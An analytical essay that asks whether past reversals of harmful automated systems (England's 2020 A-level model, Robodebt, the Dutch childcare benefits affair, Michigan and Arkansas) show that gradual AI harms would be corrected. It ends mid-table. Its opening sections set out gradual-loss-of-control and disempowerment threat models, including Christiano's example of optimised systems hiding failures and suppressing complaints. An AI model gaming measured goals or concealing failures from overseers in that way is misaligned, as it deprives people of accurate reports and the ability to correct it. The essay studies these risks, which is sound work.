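# Identifiable victims and the reversal of automated systems

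## The argument from victims and the terms it uses

Governments and companies sometimes stop using an automated system because it has harmed people. Australia ended Robodebt, a scheme that automatically calculated welfare recipients' debts and demanded repayment. A Dutch government resigned in 2021 because parents had been wrongly made to repay childcare benefits, and the US state of Oregon stopped using a child welfare algorithm. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study of the evidence people need to contest an algorithm, includes all three cases among its 30 disputes over government benefits. A *reversal* is a decision to stop or withdraw an automated system, or to undo it or its decisions, because of harm or failure.

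Researchers and commentators disagree about what such reversals imply for the future of AI. Optimists take them as evidence that people notice and correct failures of automation, and will continue to do so. Sceptics reply that the reversals happened where the damage fell heavily on particular people, who knew what had hurt them and could complain. Slow damage to a society's knowledge or institutions may have no such victims, in which case past corrections are a poor guide to whether it would be corrected.

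### Gradual loss of control

The slow damage at issue belongs to a family of scenarios known as gradual loss of control, in which people lose influence over society by transferring decisions to AI in many small steps, with no sudden takeover. An early version, *What failure looks like* by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. It is easier to measure whether a voter has been persuaded than whether the voter now understands the choice better, and easier to measure reported crime than actual crime. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal, because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for those that improve the measured number. Christiano describes police forces that drive down complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security,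 eventually by hiding failures and suppressing the complaints.

Christiano expects correction to work at first, while people recognise such problems, choose better measures and impose ad hoc restrictions. Then the job becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand it over to automated trial and error as well. After that, "there may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. Past reversals therefore cannot settle the matter by themselves, since Christiano and an optimist both predict a run of successful corrections in the early years.

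*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to institutions. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems could not run without human labour and thought. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to keep its citizens represented than one funded by taxes on their work. As AI replaces people across these systems, both kinds of influence weaken, and losses in one system lead to losses in others. For example, firms that have replaced their staff can spend their growing wealth on shaping the policy and public opinion that might have restrained them. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or conspiring. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by type, lists the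 lack of a single agent or defining event as the key characteristic of gradual loss of control.

Those who doubt that harmful automated systems would go unstopped point to the forces that have stopped bad technology before. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect markets, with help from regulators, to penalise badly controlled AI. Self-driving cars are one of their main examples. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success is causal, but they say things went differently in social media, where recommendation algorithms are also a kind of AI. That contrast fits the sceptical reply fairly well, because a car crash has a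 date, a place and often an injured person, while the effects of a news feed on its readers usually have none of these.

The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Kulveit and colleagues that "checks and balances forever" seemed more likely to him. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and disputes this remark in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025). Mowshowitz says that existing systems fail people all the time, and that things have turned out tolerably because people eventually get to say "whoops" and replace what failed. They can do this because the systems depend on their cooperation, and AI may end that dependence.

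In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised resistance. The paper cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. These examples do not involve withdrawn algorithms, but they resemble the cases that do in that the textile workers and the writers knew what threatened their living and each stood to lose a great deal.

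### Three premises and two readings

Spelled out, the sceptical reply has three premises:

1. Past reversals depended on legible, concentrated harm to identifiable people.
2. Gradual AI harms to knowledge and institutions lack such victims.
3. No other route to correction would do the same work.

If all three hold, past reversals are weak evidence on whether anyone will correct gradual harms.

No published text appears to combine the three premises, so the argument in this form is a reconstruction. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha comes closest in *Beyond the individual* (2021). She argues that AI can damage interests that belong to society as a whole, and that a legal system that relies on injured individuals to sue will often miss the damage. This is close to the second premise and part of the third, but she does not argue from past reversals.

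The nearest support for the first premise comes from collections of cases. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi and Lee, 2026) collects 43 cases in which people contested an AI system. In one that fits the premise, legal aid groups and beneficiaries sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services over a scoring tool that sharply cut the hours of home care given to disabled and elderly people. Two features limit what the collection can show. First, it includes only harms that somebody contested, so it leaves out any harm that everyone bore in silence. Second, affected individuals are only one of the four kinds of people who contest in Pi and Lee's classification. The others are public-interest groups, workers' and professional bodies, and regulators, none of whom need be victims themselves.

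Support for the third premise is more scattered. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises AI regulation for assuming that officials can identify and list the harms they are meant to prevent. If that criticism is right, regulators would be a poor substitute for victims who complain. Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic about correction for a different reason. They think people will lose the leverage with which they now enforce their complaints, even if every victim could be identified. Their pessimism therefore does not depend on the argument from victims, which might still persuade someone who rejects their account.

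"Depended on" in the first premise can mean that reversal never happens without identifiable victims (the strict reading) or that identifiable victims make reversal more likely (the weak reading). If *p* is the chance that a harmful system with identifiable victims is reversed, and *q* is the chance for one without them, then *q* is zero on the strict reading and only has to be less than *p* on the weak reading.

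A single clear case of a reversal without victims refutes the strict reading. The weak reading is compatible with any number of such cases, but testing it requires comparing how often harmful systems are reversed with and without identifiable victims. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 40 of 45 recorded reversals had identifiable victims. If 100 harmful systems had such victims and another 100 had none, the reversal rates are 40% and 5%, which strongly supports the weak reading. If 400 had such victims and only 50 had none, the rate is 10% in both groups and the victims made no difference. Telling these situations apart requires counting the harmful systems that nobody reversed, which is hard because the ones without victims are the least likely to have come to anyone's attention.

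The conclusion does not require the strict reading. If nearly all the known reversals concern harms with identifiable victims, they help to estimate *p*, but the hopeful view about gradual loss of control depends on *q*. The reading also affects how much the third premise matters. If victims merely help, then inspectors who check systems on a schedule, or engineers who find faults in their own products, could conceivably raise *q* almost to *p*, and the argument is incomplete without a reason to think they will not. On either reading, the conclusion is about evidence, so someone could accept it and still expect people to correct gradual harms, for reasons unrelated to welfare algorithms.

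### Four properties of a harm

"Legible, concentrated harm to identifiable people" runs several ideas together, and a fourth, attribution, usually comes along unstated.

An *identifiable victim* is a particular person or organisation that someone can name as harmed. *Statistical victims* can be inferred from population figures, but nobody can say who they are. Harm is *concentrated* when it is large for each person affected, and *diffuse* when it is spread so widely that each person's share is small or unnoticeable. A harm is *legible* when courts, officials and reporters can recognise and check it using their existing records and categories. *Attribution* means tracing the harm to a particular system and whoever runs it.

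The four can occur separately, but they are easy to treat as one thing because they tend to occur together in the famous cases. A billing error that takes a dollar from each of several million customers does very diffuse harm, but the company's own records list every victim by name. By contrast, each extra cancer that radiation causes among people living downwind of a nuclear test site is a disaster for the person who has it, but doctors often can't tell which patients the test harmed, because some people there would have developed cancer anyway.

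A harm can also be severe and have victims anyone could name, and still not be legible. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, give the example of shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. For years the workers took it for granted that a man would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted.

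Attribution can fail even when the victim is identifiable, the harm is severe and the criminal law covers the offence. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) records in its review of AI governance documents that in 2024 North Carolina made it a felony to create, distribute or possess AI-generated sexual imagery of identifiable minors. The police may still never find out who made such an image or what they used to make it.

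Of the four, legibility depends most on institutions and least on the harm itself. The AI safety writer Wei Dai uses the word more broadly, for safety problems that leaders and policymakers readily understand. Public databases of AI incidents illustrate the role of institutions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares their definitions. The AI Incident Database collects "harm or near harm" events, and a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". If people slowly got worse at judging whether a news report is true, even a large decline would not be an incident under a definition like AIAAIC's, because it would have no date on which it happened.

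California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents, is similarly framed around "a single incident" and has no provision for adding small ones together, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). The paper applies this point to two cases. In the first, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. An assessor would give each image a middling severity score of 2 or 3, but would give the whole pattern a 4 or 5. In the second, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, by OpenAI's figure, but no single conversation reaches the threshold.

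The people in the Grok images are identifiable victims, but the scoring does not capture the scale. The 500,000, by contrast, are people who show signs of trouble. The figure does not indicate how many of them the chatbot made worse, so any victims among them are only statistical. A legal system does not have to count this way. European rules for the financial sector already require firms to aggregate computer incidents that share a root cause.

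Some harms, such as exclusion from the benefits of AI, have none of the four properties. The people whom *Between Niti and Nyaya* reports on worried a good deal that rural communities, older people, students and small businesses might be excluded. Such exclusion has no perpetrator and no single aggrieved person, but the policy roadmap under study there still responded to it with literacy training and access to computing power. This is slight evidence against the third premise, since a government acted without a complainant. But the government responded by offering a service, while the argument is about decisions that require someone to switch a system off or admit a mistake.

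### Harm to individuals, groups and society

Smuha instead sorts harms by whose interest suffers. Individual harm is a wrongful setback to one person's interests. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks across the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm is damage to an interest that society holds as a whole, beyond that sum. Her example is a biased facial recognition system. A person of colour whom it misidentifies suffers individual harm, and all such people together suffer collective harm. The system also damages everyone else's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, including the interest of people whom no camera scans.

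A societal harm can also have individual victims. Smuha works through two further examples, the manipulation of voters with personal data and the use of algorithms in public administration, and in all three an individual harm accompanies the societal one. Somebody who loses a benefit because of an opaque and faulty system is an identifiable victim, and a lawsuit over that benefit may also help the rule of law. So showing that gradual AI harms are societal is not enough to support the second premise. It must also be true either that no individual harm accompanies them or that the people harmed will not act on it.

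Smuha names three obstacles to challenging the harm a system causes. The *knowledge gap problem* is that people often do not notice what an opaque system has done to them, and when they do, they have trouble proving that the system caused it. The *threshold problem* is that people know about the harm but find it too small to be worth challenging. The *egocentrism problem* is that people consent to a practice, or put up with it, because they benefit from it themselves. A voter who hands over personal data for a free app has arguably waived any complaint about being manipulated with that data. The waiver also weakens the position of anyone who wants to complain on the voter's behalf, even though other people will live under the government that the manipulated votes elect.

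Societal harm is also hard to pursue because it tends to appear long after the practice that caused it began, and because it is less tangible than an oil spill. It usually comes from repetition, so no single use of a system does noticeable damage and no single user feels responsible. Smuha finds this "many hands" difficulty at three levels: several components interact within one system, several people within the organisation that runs it, and several organisations within a network that all use similar systems. Attributing the harm requires tracing it through all three levels, and at the outermost there may be no single cause.

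In the legal systems she has in mind, *standing*, the right to bring a case, mostly depends on harm to oneself. She proposes remedies borrowed from environmental law, which relaxes that requirement.

### From injury to complaint

An injured person has to go through mental steps before filing a complaint, and the standard account of this process is by Felstiner and colleagues. It starts with an "unperceived injurious experience", such as that of somebody downwind of a test site who has cancer and does not know it. *Naming* is recognising that a particular experience has been injurious. *Blaming* turns the injury into a grievance, when the injured person holds someone at fault and believes that something might be done about it. *Claiming* is taking the grievance to the party held responsible and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, delays or offers too little, there is a dispute, which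 begins to appear in courts and statistics only at this point.

Most injuries never get that far, and Felstiner and colleagues report that most drop out early. People do not see the experience as an injury, or they see it and blame nobody, or they complain to friends but not to those responsible. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that naming may affect how much conflict a society has more than any later step does. They also note that other people can keep someone from perceiving an injury. For instance, those responsible for the radiation may control the information about it. Christiano's police force, with its suppressed complaints, would be a large-scale case of this.

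Smuha's obstacles correspond fairly well to these steps. The knowledge gap prevents naming, and it also prevents blaming when people know they are worse off but not why. Someone who has accepted a practice for personal gain has little reason to blame anyone for it. The threshold problem arises at the last step, when a person with a clear grievance decides it isn't worth pursuing.

Felstiner and colleagues separate a grievance from a complaint against no one in particular, such as one about the weather or, perhaps, inflation. Inflation is a useful comparison for gradual AI harms because everybody notices it and nearly everybody suffers from it, but there is no one to hold responsible. However, they define a grievance from the point of view of the person who has it, so the blame does not have to be accurate. Jedlička similarly remarks that whether AI really caused layoffs matters less than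 whom or what the public comes to blame. This counts against the second premise. Even when a harm's causes are hopelessly tangled, a great many people could be sure they know who did it, and governments do respond to such people, though they may not fix the right thing.

The argument is difficult to test in practice. To learn why some shipyard workers know they are ill and others do not, a researcher has to find those who are ill without knowing it, and asking about their symptoms may alert them to the illness. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by using data gathered without questioning anyone. If 30% of an exposed population will develop cancer and only 10% know they are sick, the other 20% are statistical victims. Nobody has an equivalent base rate for damage to public knowledge, so researchers cannot calculate the number of statistical victims in the same way.

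### When complaining pays

Even people who have named an injury and know whom to blame may leave the claiming to others. The classic explanation is in the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which showed that a group of people with a shared interest will not necessarily act to further it as one person would, contrary to a common assumption in the social sciences. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who stayed at home, and in a large group one person's contribution makes almost no difference to whether it succeeds. So rational, self-interested members of a large group will not contribute, even if they agree unanimously about the goal and how to reach it, unless something else moves them, such as compulsion or a separate reward that only contributors get.

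Small groups can do better, because one member may have a large enough stake to act alone. If success is worth *V* to the whole group, a member's share of it is *s*, and the campaign costs *C*, that member will pay for the entire campaign when *sV* is greater than *C*. A member of a group of three could easily have a third of the benefit, but a typical share among three million is negligible. Olson concludes from the same reasoning that in small groups the small tend to "exploit" the great, because whoever has most to lose does the work and the others enjoy the result. His last chapter describes the opposite extreme, the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence.

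A self-interested person complains about their own loss if the chance of success multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost of complaining. Suppose a faulty automated system costs the public $60 million in total, and a complaint has a 10% chance of success and costs $50 in time and postage. The loss might fall on 20,000 people or on 60 million.

| | 20,000 victims | 60 million victims |
|---|---|---|
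| Loss per person | $3,000 | $1 |
| Expected gain from a complaint | $300 | $0.10 |
| Cost of a complaint | $50 | $50 |
| Does a self-interested person complain? | Yes | No |

The total damage is the same in both cases, but the authorities can expect thousands of complaints in one and none in the other. A complaint costs $50 and has a one-in-ten chance of recovering the loss, so it is worth making only if the loss is more than $500. Better odds would not help the 60 million people who lost $1 each, because even a certain refund would not cover the $50. At the current odds, the cost of complaining would have to fall below ten cents. Their silence is also reasonable for the group as a whole, because if they all complained separately, they would spend $3 billion to recover an expected $6 million.

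The sum leaves out anger and principle, which lead some people to spend $50 to get a dollar back. More importantly, it explains why people seek refunds better than why systems are withdrawn. Each of the 20,000 has good reason to pursue $3,000. But getting the system withdrawn is a shared benefit, and 20,000 is already a large group by Olson's standards, so each of them could take the refund and leave the campaign to the others. An agency could also quietly pay those who complained and keep the system running for everyone else. Heavy individual losses lead people to complain, but something further has to turn their complaints into a decision to withdraw the system.

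One such thing is the class action, a lawsuit in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In the usual American form for money claims, the other members are included unless they opt out, so they need not spend $50 or even know about the case. A lawyer working for a share of the proceeds decides whether to sue. If the lawyer's share is 25% and the chance of success is still 10%, the expected fee on $60 million is $1.5 million, and the case is worth bringing if it costs less than that. For the same $60 million total, this calculation doesn't depend on whether each victim lost $3,000 or $1, apart from the expense of sending out 60 million small payments.

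The lawyer here is an *aggregator*, someone who sees that many separate complaints share one cause. A reporter, a union, a campaign or an official can do the same. Aggregators do not always work for a fee. Legal aid groups helped bring the Arkansas case, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued over a similar Medicaid tool in Idaho. Olson conceded that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic organisations, so it does not predict the behaviour of the groups that have brought some of the best-known challenges to automated systems.

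A class action therefore weakens the argument from victims where the harm is diffuse and the loss is in money. But a class action still needs a defendant to whom someone can attribute the harm, at least one claimant with a loss of their own, and a loss that a court can put a figure on. If the system had instead left 60 million voters slightly worse informed, there would be no $60 million from which a lawyer could take a quarter, and any one voter would find it hard to identify their own loss.

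## How students, welfare recipients and parents got automated decisions reversed

The best-known reversals of automated decisions concern exam grades and welfare payments. In nearly every case, the harm reached people in a message addressed to them, such as a grade or a bill. The authorities had the names of those affected from the start, but took between four days and many years to reverse the decisions.

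### England's A-level grades

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus. They included A-levels, which students take at about 18 and on which most university offers depend. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, wrote in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that the aim was to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam.

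For every subject, schools sent in a grade for each student and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual expected the grades to be generous, so it built a statistical model to standardise them. Ofqual explained in *GCSE and A level consultation outcomes and autumn exam series proposals* (2020) that the model would put more weight on a school's past results in a subject than on its teachers' grades, and would ignore any trend of improvement in those results.

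In a large class the teachers' grades dropped out of the calculation altogether. The model first worked out what share of the class should get each grade:

share = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. *q* is the share of this year's class predicted to get it, based on their earlier exam results, and *p* is the same prediction for the past classes. *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results were on record. In an invented example, 10% of past students got an A*, the top grade, *q* is 17%, *p* is 12%, and everyone's earlier results are on record. The share is then 10% + (17% − 12%) = 15%, or three students in a class of 20. The top three in the teachers' ranking get an A*. If the teachers had recommended five, the fourth and fifth drop to an A, however good they are. A further adjustment kept the national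 results close to those of earlier years.

Critics saw the problem well before any grades came out. One warned that the method would judge students "on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit" and predicted that improving schools would lose out. The warning appears in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set of official emails named after the journalist who requested them. Ofqual published a film and a factsheet about the model, but told head teachers in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that it would not release the precise details until results days.

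The students got their results on 13 August. The model had lowered about 280,000 of the grades teachers had submitted (39.1%) and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more.

Students could compare their results with what their teachers thought. They already had the predicted grades from their university applications, and once the results were out, schools were free to tell them which grades they had submitted. A student with an A from the teacher and a C from the model had grounds to complain without needing to understand the formula. Nobody could say which of the 280,000 lowered grades were wrong, because the exams never took place. Teachers had been generous on the whole, so many of these students would have got the lower grade anyway. In that sense the students whom the model treated wrongly were statistical victims, but every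 student with a lowered grade could use the teacher's grade to claim plausibly to be one of them.

Students could easily tell that others were affected, because results came out everywhere on the same morning, head teachers could see all the lowered grades at their schools, and Ofqual published national figures that day. The figures also showed a gap between private and state schools that no student could have seen from their own results. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives. Teachers' grades stood in classes of about five students or fewer, and private schools have more small classes.

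Schools, reporters, campaigning lawyers and the students who organised protests in Westminster that weekend all brought individual complaints together. The legal group Foxglove backed a lawsuit threatened by Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student from west London. Ofqual allowed only schools, not individual students, to appeal against grades, which probably pushed people towards collective action. Results day itself gave reporters a reason to cover the story. Two days earlier, the Scottish government had given them another by abandoning a similar model after a week of protest.

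The UK government at first stood by the results, but offered to let students appeal using their mock exam grades. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On Monday 17 August, Ofqual and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, gave way and let students have the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The final figures in FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) use these higher grades.

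This is some of the best evidence for the first premise. For months, people could already object that the model judged students by their school, but nobody could yet name the students affected, and Ofqual kept the model. Ofqual dropped it within four days of the results identifying those students. The comparison is imperfect because results day also revealed the scale of the changes and the details that Ofqual had withheld.

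The reversal also slightly disadvantaged students from other years who had to compete with the higher grades. Ofqual had wanted the grades to have "the same currency" as those of other years, so that students could compete fairly with people who took real exams. After the reversal, nearly two-fifths of A-level grades were A or above, up from about a quarter in 2019. The students from other years could not have identified what they lost, and they did not protest. The government therefore ended a harm concentrated on one group of students partly by accepting a small harm spread across many others.

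### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler arithmetic and lasted much longer. According to the summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the department that paid welfare benefits developed the scheme, and a minister proposed it in 2015 as a budget measure to recover overpayments going back to 2010. Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and the benefit falls as income rises. The tax office has an annual figure. To compare the two, the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year, a method known as income averaging.

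A person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$13,000 in total, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half. They correctly report no income while on benefits, so they owe nothing. But averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which makes it look as if they hid A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. Under a simplified version of the real rules, in which the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the person appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights and gets a bill for A$2,600.

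Income averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady full-time wages are not usually on unemployment benefit. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed, because Australia's tax year and academic year do not coincide. He told the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had warned about averaging in 2017, and had found it hard to believe at the time that the department could really be doing it.

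Victims received a letter about a discrepancy, followed by a debt. To disprove it they needed payslips, sometimes from six years earlier and from employers that no longer existed. The letters did not explain the averaging clearly enough for most people to follow, so recipients who knew they had reported honestly could still wonder whether they had made a mistake. Many of them had trouble with what Felstiner and colleagues call naming, even though the harm was a specific dollar amount in a letter.

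They learned around the turn of 2017 that the problem was widespread. The department had begun sending far more letters, many of which arrived just before Christmas, and newspapers picked up the story. Volunteers started a campaign called #NotMyDebt, whose website published people's accounts of their debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate inquiry investigated in 2017. By the middle of that year the scheme had many thousands of identifiable victims and national news coverage, but it continued until the end of 2019.

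People who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that numerous decisions at the tribunal's first level rejected income averaging. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and they did not bind the department in other cases, so a successful challenge removed only that person's debt. The department did not change its practice, nor did it appeal, which could have produced a public precedent.

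Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, looked for a case that would end in a ruling on the averaging method. Its first client, a nurse named Madeleine Masterton, sued in the Federal Court in early 2019. The department recalculated her debt, found that she owed nothing and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The department also reduced the debt of the second client, Deanna Amato, to almost nothing, but it had already taken her tax refund, so she still had a claim for interest. In September 2019 the solicitor-general, the government's most senior adviser on court cases, concluded that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful. The department stopped raising them in November, and about a week later the government agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid.

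So the decision to stop came from ministers and officials who expected to lose in court. They had been warned long before. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports the Royal Commission's findings that one department told another in early 2015 that the scheme needed a change in the law, and that the proposal that later went to cabinet was misleading. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister's office accuses the previous government of ignoring victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years. The accusation comes from a rival party that had promised the inquiry in its election campaign, but the commission's findings support it.

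Compensating the victims took longer than stopping the scheme and is still going on. In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money it had collected on debts based on averaged income. The law firm Gordon Legal had already brought a class action, whose lead applicant, Katherine Prygodicz, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000. The first settlement added A$112 million, which covered only interest on the money people had paid. About half of the victims would have got less than A$100, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025).

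The Royal Commission sat from 2022 to 2023, after the scheme had ended. It brought out evidence about what the government had known, which Gordon Legal used in 2024 to appeal against the first settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes the average compensation A$3,800, and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

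Estimates of the number of victims run from about 450,000 to more than 500,000. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* reports 450,000 people in the class action, so fewer than a third of them registered for the new money. These victims had been named, and they had a lawyer, a defendant and a fund to claim from. The government had also written directly to those who were eligible, and registration was free. Some of those who didn't register had probably moved, lost track of the case or had enough of letters about Robodebt.

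### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands can get a state benefit that covers most of the cost of childcare, and they pay the rest themselves. The tax authority pays the benefit. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. The officials did not learn why an application had scored highly. Whether the applicant was Dutch was one of the inputs, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing nationality unlawfully. (The model is separate from SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that a court stopped in 2020.)

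The model only selected people for checks, and the way officials and courts then applied the law ruined them. Suppose a parent received €10,000 in benefit for a year, owed €1,000 as their own contribution and paid only €900. The tax authority would decide that the parent had not met the conditions and was entitled to nothing, then reclaim the whole €10,000. A late supporting document could have the same effect (DutchNews, 2023). Many of these parents could not get a repayment plan because the authority had labelled them as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that parents lost their homes and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

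That makes the case an imperfect example. The demands for full repayment began years before the risk model, and some of the harshest treatment did not involve the model, because fraud investigators also pursued every client of particular childminding agencies. Parents who complained did not know that a model existed. They complained that the tax authority called honest people frauds, and the model came to light as a by-product of those complaints.

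*Parents faced unprecedented injustice* (NL Times, 2020) describes how parents' benefits were stopped without any reasons given. Parents then received a demand for repayment. Somebody in this position would naturally suspect a mistake in their own paperwork, and often there was a trivial one. Going to court did not help much, since the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

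In 2014 investigators stopped the benefits of around 300 parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. The pattern became visible by chance, because the agency's owner was married to a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who could see that hundreds of families with nothing in common except the agency had been treated the same way. She took on their cases and obtained documents from the tax authority. The National Ombudsman examined this group in 2017, found the authority's conduct disproportionate and recommended compensation.

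In the same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate these parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. From 2018 two reporters, Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, published a long series of stories. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt from a governing party and Renske Leijten from the opposition, kept asking questions that ministers answered badly. Documents prompted most of the news coverage. In December 2019, for example, parents received their own case files with page after page blacked out, which made a striking photograph. The responsible junior minister resigned that month.

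DutchNews' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) summarises a parliamentary committee's conclusion, reported in December 2020, that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a part in the wrong done to the parents. The government resigned in January 2021 as an act of accountability, but this reversed no decision about any parent. An election was due in March anyway, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won it. The decisions were reversed by the move to cancel the parents' debts and pay each recognised victim at least €30,000 in compensation.

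Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of the compensation, told parliament in February 2026 that officials had assessed all of the roughly 69,000 applications by the end of 2025 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). Recognised parents had received €40,400 on average. Many say they lost more than this, and about 9,000 of them were waiting for a committee that could handle about 900 cases a year. The government has since steered them towards faster routes with standard amounts and aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. By July, it had counted more than 20,000 claims for additional damage and expected about 26,000, according to a second letter (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

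It is still not settled who the victims were. In the early years of the compensation scheme, officials made a quick first check of each applicant. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports that 14,805 parents failed this check but later turned out to be victims. In June 2026, however, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Many of them had lost their benefit for not answering letters, and the compensation officials had assumed that the authority could not prove it had sent any. Palmen calls NRC's report incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the mailing records prove only that a standard letter went out. A proper answer, she says, would require hearing every parent's story again, which she refuses to do because of the distress it would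 cause.

An agency can know a person's name and still be unable to identify them as a victim. The tax authority always knew which parents it had billed, but its records were too poor to show what each parent had sent in and how an official had handled it, so it could not tell which parents it had wronged.

### Michigan and Arkansas

Two American cases show how much depends on what victims can compare the decision with. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud and issue the findings without human review. It made some of the same errors as Robodebt because it could spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over weeks when they had earned nothing. The state admitted that 93% of the findings made without human review were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

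The agency added heavy fines to the alleged overpayments and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money. It sent many of its questions and notices to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended, so they found out about the accusation when money disappeared from their pay.

Lawyers and a trade union, the United Auto Workers, gathered the cases and sued in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August of that year, and a settlement of the union's case required it to review the old ones. Compensation took much longer. A separate class action ended in January 2024 with US$20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The system had accused tens of thousands of people, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement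 for jobless claimants* (2024).

In Arkansas, disabled people whose home care was cut by an automated system knew at once, because they could compare their hours with the year before. Until 2016, nurses had decided how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should get. The state then brought in the scoring tool that legal aid lawyers and beneficiaries later challenged. It used about 60 facts about a person's condition to place them in a category with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

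People who lost hours of care called Legal Aid of Arkansas, and its lawyer Kevin De Liban noticed that the calls had a common cause. In the lawsuits that followed, the lawyers also found mistakes in the software that clients could not have seen from home, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy. A state judge stopped the use of the tool in 2018 because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. Although the department had failed the public at large, only people who had lost care could take it to court over this.

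### Why one reversal took days and the others years

All five systems made decisions about individuals, so every victim was already in an official database. Each victim stood to lose something very important to them, and in each case an aggregator saw many complaints together. These shared features fit the first premise, but the cases are famous because the challenges succeeded, and the features cannot explain why some challenges took so much longer than others.

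| Case | What victims could compare the decision with | Main aggregators | Time until the practice stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades | The teacher's grade | Schools, students, reporters, campaigning lawyers | 4 days |
| Michigan | Their own work records, if they learned of the accusation | Lawyers, a trade union | 22 months |
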